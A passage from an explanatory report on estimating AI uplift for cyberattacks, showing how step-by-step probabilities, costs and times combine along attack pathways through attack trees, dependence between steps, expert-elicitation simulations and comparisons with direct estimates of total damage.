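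The median forecast for when AI would reach this level was 2031 among their experts and 2029 among their superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. When they wrote the report, no version without strong cyber safeguards was public, so they didn't consider the 25% level reached. But they found it hard to rule out that an unrestricted model of that quality would reach it.

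If an AI agent can complete the step by itself, as in the follow-up to the RAND trial, nearly all participants might succeed in a study that gives them unrestricted access. To estimate the added harm, the assessor would then need to know how many willing attackers could get the same access.

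## How step estimates combine into an estimate for the whole pathway

Completing a single step rarely harms anyone, so an assessor has to combine the step estimates into an estimate for the whole attack. The rule for combining them depends on which quantity was estimated and on whether the attacker can work on several steps at once or choose between routes.

### Rules from attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. The attacker has to complete every branch at an AND node but only one at an OR node. To find the cheapest attack, an analyst adds the costs at each AND node and takes the lowest cost at each OR node.

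In Schneier's example of a locked safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay enough that a bribe would cost $80,000, the attacker switches to another route that costs $60,000. Raising the price of the bribe by $60,000 therefore makes opening the safe only $40,000 more expensive. An assessor who left out the second route would overstate the benefit of the pay rise, even if her estimates for the bribe were correct.

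Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, showed that the same method works for many other quantities. Each quantity needs one rule for steps that are all required and another for alternatives. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) allows a separate rule for steps that must happen in order, which matters when the quantity is time. The table gives the usual rules.

| Quantity | All steps, one after another | All steps, at the same time | One of several routes |
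|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Multiply, with each step conditional on the earlier ones | Multiply, allowing for dependence | Highest |
| Cost | Add | Add | Lowest |
| Time | Add | Longest | Shortest |
| Failed attempts | Add | Add | Lowest |
| Minimum skill | Highest | Highest | Lowest |

Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, point out that an analyst must specify the question fully before choosing a rule for combining estimates. "How long does the attack take?" isn't specific enough, because the answer depends on whether one person does all the steps in turn or a team divides them. *ADTool* (2013), a program for drawing and evaluating such trees, has separate settings for the two cases.

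The rule for steps done at the same time also needs care when the times are averages. Suppose two steps each take either 2 or 10 weeks, with equal probability. Each takes 6 weeks on average, but the attacker has to wait for the slower one, which takes 10 weeks three times in four. The pair therefore takes 8 weeks on average, not the 6 weeks an assessor would get by taking the longer of the two averages.

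Alternative routes make probabilities harder to combine. The table's rule gives the chance that the attacker's best route succeeds. In the worked example of *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021), the attacker can take either one step with a 7% chance of success, or two steps with chances of 95% and 1%. The second route has a chance of just under 1%, so the rule gives 7%. An attacker who can try both routes has a higher chance of success than that.

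Murray and colleagues use two kinds of node for alternative routes. At an OR node the attacker can try every route, and at a CHOICE node trying one rules out the others. If two routes have a 30% and a 20% chance of success and don't affect each other, an attacker who can try both has a 44% chance of success (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). An attacker who can try only one has a 30% chance if she picks the better route, and 25% if she picks at random.

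The formula for trying several routes applies only if the routes succeed or fail independently, and routes that share a step do not. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a network and then two independent ways of reaching the backups, each with a 50% chance. The chance that at least one works is 75%, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5 × 75% = 37.5%. An assessor who treated these as two separate pathways, each with a 25% chance, would get 1 − 0.75² = 43.75%, which is too high because it gives the attacker two independent chances to get into the network. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating shared steps only once.

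### The three-step example as a whole pathway

The invented pathway in the first section has three steps in order. Step A has a 50% chance per attempt, step B 10% and step C 80%. The chance of getting through all three without a single failure is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 4%

If the attacker repeats each step until it works, the expected times add up to 2 + 20 + 25 = 47 weeks, and the expected costs to $4,000 + $50,000 + $100,000 = $154,000. The expected number of failures is about ten, but that total is hard to interpret because a failure at step C costs 16 times as much as one at step B. The pathway requires at least a specialist's skill because step A does.

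An attacker with a deadline needs a further calculation. Let a, b and c be the number of attempts that steps A, B and C take. An attempt at A lasts one week, at B two weeks and at C 20 weeks, so the attacker finishes within a year if

a + 2b + 20c ≤ 52

Three attempts at step C would take 60 weeks, so the attacker has to succeed on the first or second. The first attempt succeeds 80% of the time, leaving 32 weeks for A and B. The second is the one that succeeds 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time, leaving 12 weeks.

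The next task is to find the chance F(w) of completing A and B within w weeks. Step B takes exactly b attempts with probability 0.1 × 0.9^(b−1), and that leaves w − 2b weeks for step A. Step A works within that time with probability 1 − 0.5^(w−2b). So

F(w) = Σ 0.1 × 0.9^(b−1) × (1 − 0.5^(w−2b))

The sum covers every b that leaves at least one week for step A, which means up to 15 attempts when w is 32 and up to 5 when w is 12. It gives F(32) = 78.6% and F(12) = 38.7%. The chance of finishing within 52 weeks is therefore

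0.8 × 78.6% + 0.16 × 38.7% = 69%

The same step estimates give a 4% chance that every step works the first time and a 69% chance that an attacker who can keep trying succeeds within a year. In an intermediate case, a failure at any step sends the attacker back to step A, perhaps because the defenders have replaced the equipment she was attacking.

| After a failure, the attacker | Chance of success within 52 weeks | Time | Cost |
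|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 4% | 23 weeks if successful | $87,000 if successful |
| Starts again from step A | 45% | 75 weeks on average | $212,500 on average |
| Repeats only the failed step | 69% | 47 weeks on average | $154,000 on average |

An assessor who asks only for the chance that each step succeeds can't tell which row applies. She also has to ask how much progress the attacker loses when a step fails.

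The middle row also shows why adding up costs can mislead. A pass through all three steps costs $87,000, but most passes end early. The attacker always pays $2,000 for step A, pays $5,000 for step B half the time, and pays $80,000 for step C only 5% of the time. The average pass therefore costs $8,500. One pass in 25 succeeds, so a success costs 25 × $8,500 = $212,500 on average. If the attacker could do the steps in the order C, A, B, a pass would still succeed 4% of the time, but it would cost $83,600 on average. Reordering the steps doesn't change the product of the probabilities, so an assessor with only probabilities would miss the difference.

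The choice of pathway estimate also affects how much uplift an assessor finds. The table compares two AI systems. One doubles the chance of success at step B, and the other halves the length of an attempt at step C without changing its cost. The attacker repeats only failed steps.

| | No failures | Expected time | Expected cost | Success within 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 47 weeks | $154,000 | 69% |
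| AI doubles step B's chance of success | 8% | 37 weeks | $129,000 | 87% |
| AI halves the length of step C | 4% | 34.5 weeks | $154,000 | 85% |

Both systems help a persistent attacker about equally, but the product of the step probabilities shows uplift only from the first.

### When the same attackers succeed at every step

Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of completing the whole pathway only if each one is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose experts say that 10% of attackers can complete each of three steps. If success at each step is independent of success at the others, the chance of completing all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if the same 10% of attackers succeed at every step, the chance is 10%, because anyone who completes the first step also completes the second and third.

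This also affects uplift. If AI doubles the share of attackers who can complete each step, the chance of completing all three rises eightfold in the first case, from 0.1% to 0.8%, which is a gain of 0.7 percentage points. In the second case it doubles from 10% to 20%, a gain of 10 percentage points. An assessor who wrongly assumes that the steps are independent would therefore underestimate both the risk and the percentage points AI adds to it, but overestimate the factor by which AI multiplies it.

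Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose one team in ten is skilled and has an 82% chance at each step, while the others have a 2% chance. The average for each step is still 10%. But 82% of the teams that complete the first step are skilled, so about 68% of the teams that reach the second step complete it. Nearly all the teams left by then are skilled, and about 82% of those complete the third. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.1 × 0.68 × 0.82, or about 5.5%, which is 55 times the 0.1% chance if the steps were independent.

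An expert asked about the third step therefore has to picture only the teams that have got that far. Specifying the attacker more narrowly also helps. The assessor could ask separately about skilled and unskilled teams, multiply the step probabilities within each group, and then combine the results. Murray and colleagues argue that specifying the AI model's benchmark score accounts for some of the dependence between steps, because a better model tends to raise success at several steps together. But the score doesn't distinguish a skilled team from an unskilled one using the same model.

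### Is it enough to assume success at the previous step?

When SaferAI's experts estimate a step, they assume only that the previous step succeeded. Murray and colleagues say this gives the same overall chance of success as assuming that every earlier step succeeded, because an attack in their models fails if any step fails.

Multiplying step estimates can give the wrong answer if each estimate assumes only that the previous step succeeded. Suppose steps 1 and 2 each succeed half the time, independently, and each success leaves a trace. Defenders always block step 3 if both traces are present, and otherwise it always succeeds. Half of the attackers who succeed at step 2 also succeeded at step 1 and will be blocked, so the chance of success at step 3, given success at step 2, is 50%. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. But defenders block every attacker who completes the first two steps,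 so the chance of completing the whole pathway is zero.

The claim holds if nobody can succeed at a step without having succeeded at all the earlier ones. "She completed step 2" is then the same condition as "she completed steps 1 and 2". Many intrusions largely work this way, since an attacker can't move between a company's machines before getting into its network. But an attacker can write malicious software without having found a victim. Murray and colleagues also note that attackers may use tactics in a different order or more than once, and that the steps in their formula needn't follow the order of the attack.

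Their experts may well have pictured an attacker who had completed all the earlier steps, and if so the estimates are fine. An assessor can remove the doubt by asking the experts to assume that, as Anterola and colleagues do in their biological model. This adds a few words to the question but requires no extra estimates.

### From step probabilities to a range of annual damage

SaferAI multiplies the pathway's chance of success by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year and the damage per success. If 50 groups each made two attempts a year at the three-step pathway, gave up after any failure and caused $10 million of damage per success, the expected damage would be

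50 × 2 × 4% × $10 million = $40 million a year

If the same groups repeated failed steps and each ran one year-long campaign, the calculation would use 69% and one attempt, which gives $345 million. Combining the 69% with two attempts a year would be wrong, because each campaign already takes the whole year. The panels that estimate attempts and success have to use the same definition of an attempt.

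The inputs are uncertain, so SaferAI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws one value for every factor from the curves fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the annual damage. Together, the runs give a range of possible values for the expected damage.

Picking one expert per run keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 50% chance. The first expert's estimates imply that 0.1% of attacks succeed, and the second's imply 12.5%. Picking one expert per run gives an average of 6.3%. If the computer picked an expert separately for each step, the average would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, and many runs would mix the views of experts who disagree about how capable attackers are.

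The same problem can arise within one expert's answers. If she isn't sure how capable a criminal group is, her estimates for several steps could all be too high or all too low. SaferAI's simulation draws a value for each step separately, so it will often combine a high value for one with a low value for another. Murray and colleagues say an assessor could add a shared cause to the model, such as the attacker's skill, or link the values with a statistical tool called a copula. They didn't use copulas because they wanted to keep the model simple. Copulas would also require the experts to estimate how strongly the steps are linked.

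Ignoring the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers can also distort the total. Suppose AI doubled the chance of success, and this in turn doubled the number of attackers. The damage would quadruple, but an expert who considered only the chance of success would report a doubling.

#### What the range leaves out

The range describes the experts' uncertainty about the average, so it isn't a forecast of damage in a particular year. Suppose an attack that would do $1 billion of damage has a 5% chance of happening each year, so the expected annual damage is $50 million. If the experts were certain of both numbers, every run would give $50 million, although the actual damage would be zero in most years and $1 billion in the others. A government that wants to know the chance of losing more than $500 million needs a second simulation, in which attacks succeed or fail at random.

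Even the average may be too low if a few extreme attacks account for much of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these attacks separately, because experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating a mean. In the ransomware model that both human experts and AI-simulated experts assessed, the humans' average total risk was above the middle half of the simulated values because a minority of runs with very high damage pulled it up.

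The estimates also leave out routes that nobody thought of. Risk models often include a "leak" term for these, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If the listed routes give a 20% chance of success and unlisted routes independently give a 10% chance, the true chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%.

Some attacks also pass from one group to another. Murray and colleagues modelled hackers who steal passwords and sell them, and then made a rougher estimate of the damage buyers do. They suggest connecting such a model to their ransomware models. That would change how the step estimates combine, because each group needs only enough skill for its own part, and the seller's success is weak evidence of the buyer's skill.

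#### Which step or factor adds most

Once the steps are part of one calculation, an assessor can also work out how much each contributes. SaferAI does this with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For a step with probability p, −ln p measures how much the step reduces the overall chance of success. In the three-step example, the values are 0.69 for A, 2.30 for B and 0.22 for C, so B accounts for 72% of the total, A for 22% and C for 7%. By expected cost, however, C accounts for 65%, so which step is the bottleneck depends on the measure used, even when the steps share a formula.

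Murray and colleagues divide up the uplift in the same way. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, the attempts each makes by 1.2, their chance of success by 2 and the damage by 1.1. The risk nearly quadruples. On a logarithmic scale, attackers account for 29% of the increase, attempts for 13%, success for 50% and damage for 7%. Across their nine models, no factor was consistently the largest, and attempts per attacker never ranked first. An assessor who asked only about the success of each step would have missed a large part of the estimated uplift in some scenarios. However, AI-simulated experts supplied the uplift estimates for eight of the nine models, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

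### Keeping cost and time in the same model

An assessor who calculates each quantity separately can end up describing an attack that doesn't exist. Suppose one route costs $50,000 and has a 30% chance of success, and another costs $10,000 and has a 20% chance. Following the rules in the first table, the assessor would report the highest probability, 30%, and the lowest cost, $10,000, but neither route gives an attacker a 30% chance for $10,000.

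One solution is to keep every route that might be the best choice for some attacker. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) does this with a Pareto front, a list that leaves out any attack if another does at least as much damage for less money, or more damage for the same money. An assessor can use the list to find the most damage an attacker could do with a given budget, or the lowest cost of doing a given amount of damage. This suits the question of what each attacker tier can do, because each tier has its own budget. The paper also covers expected damage for attacks that may fail.

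An assessor also has to track time and money together, because the same failures use up both. In the three-step example, an attacker who repeats failed steps has a 69% chance of finishing within 52 weeks if money is unlimited, and a 59% chance of finishing on a budget of $150,000 if there is no deadline. With both limits, the chance is still about 59%, because nearly every attacker who finishes within the budget also meets the deadline. Multiplying the two chances would give 41%, which is too low.

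Priced timed automata model a process that moves from one state to another while a clock measures the time and a running total measures the cost. *Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis via Priced Timed Automata* (Kumar, Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) converts attack trees into these models and uses software to search for the best attack under given limits. The models can include steps that must wait for others and steps that several routes share. They also need more input, since experts must estimate both a cost and a time for every step, and the assessor must specify which steps can overlap. For the three-step example, an ordinary simulation that records the weeks and dollars spent on each attempt would be enough.

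SaferAI's model, by contrast, has no running total of time or money. Both affect its results only through other estimates, such as the number of attempts per year. That keeps the calculation short, but an assessor who wants to know what would happen if a group's budget doubled has to ask the experts again.

A third approach is to leave the quantities separate. The Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on new reactor designs, has a method for assessing how hard it would be for a state to use a civilian nuclear system to make weapons. The method measures each pathway's technical difficulty, cost and time separately. With this approach, the estimate for the three-step example would be that the pathway needs a specialist, $154,000 and 47 weeks. Analysts don't have to decide how many dollars a week is worth, and readers can see which attackers lack the skill, money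 or time.

Such a profile is enough to rank two pathways if one is harder in every respect. If one costs less but takes longer, the reader needs to know whether money or time matters more to the attacker. The reader also can't tell from the profile whether a risk threshold has been crossed, because calculating expected damage requires a probability.

### Asking experts for the total damage instead

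An assessor could avoid combining steps by describing an AI model to experts and asking how much damage it would cause in a year. Supporters of this approach doubt that a product of four factors includes everything important. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals may join in. Companies that lose a lot of money will improve their defences, and they may use the same AI to find and fix their own security flaws. An expert can allow for these changes when estimating the total damage, but not when estimating only the chance of getting into a network.

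They also argue that easy agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about something the organisers left out or about how the steps fit together. A step-by-step model hides this disagreement because the organisers have already chosen which steps to include and how to combine them.

SaferAI's researchers reply that narrower questions are easier to answer, and say that experts in their workshops told them so. An expert asked for total damage has to imagine the attackers, targets, methods and defences, and two experts may imagine very different attacks. The organisers would then struggle to tell whether the experts disagreed about the facts or had interpreted the question differently. Estimating each step also shows where the risk comes from. SaferAI's researchers cite older studies in which people estimated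 quantities better in parts than as a whole, but acknowledge that the findings may not apply to their models and that combining the answers could lose any accuracy gained from the narrower questions.

Whether multiplying step estimates is more accurate than estimating the whole pathway directly depends largely on how far the errors in the steps cancel out. Suppose an assessor multiplies ten estimates, each too high or too low by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8. If all ten estimates are too high, the product is too high by a factor of 6.2. A direct estimate that is wrong by a factor of three would be less accurate than the first product but more accurate than the second.

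Little evidence shows which case is more realistic. In the Baltic Cyber Shield exercise, the experts' estimates for one step were all too high, so averaging more of them wouldn't have removed the error. But the exercise doesn't show whether an expert who is too high on one step is also too high on the next. To find out, researchers would need to check one panel's estimates for several steps of the same attack.

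Halstead and Righetti's worm estimates allow a rough comparison between multiplying separate factors and asking about the outcome directly. Multiplying the factors gave $1–10 billion a year in added damage from AI. They also asked directly for the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage. The median expert's estimate rose from about 12% to 41% with AI, which implies at least $2.9 billion a year in added damage. The median superforecaster's rose from about 5% to 15%, which implies at least $1 billion. Both figures fall within the $1–10 billion range, but they are only lower limits, because a worm could cause far more than $10 billion of damage. The range is also so wide that quite different direct estimates would have fallen within it.

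SaferAI's researchers want to try both methods and use the direct estimates to find where their models are unrealistic. An expert who has just seen the model's total may keep her own estimate close to it, so an assessor could ask for the total first, then for the steps, and then show each expert what her step estimates imply. If the step estimates imply $40 million a year and she had said $400 million, she can say whether she misjudged a step or was thinking of something the model leaves out.
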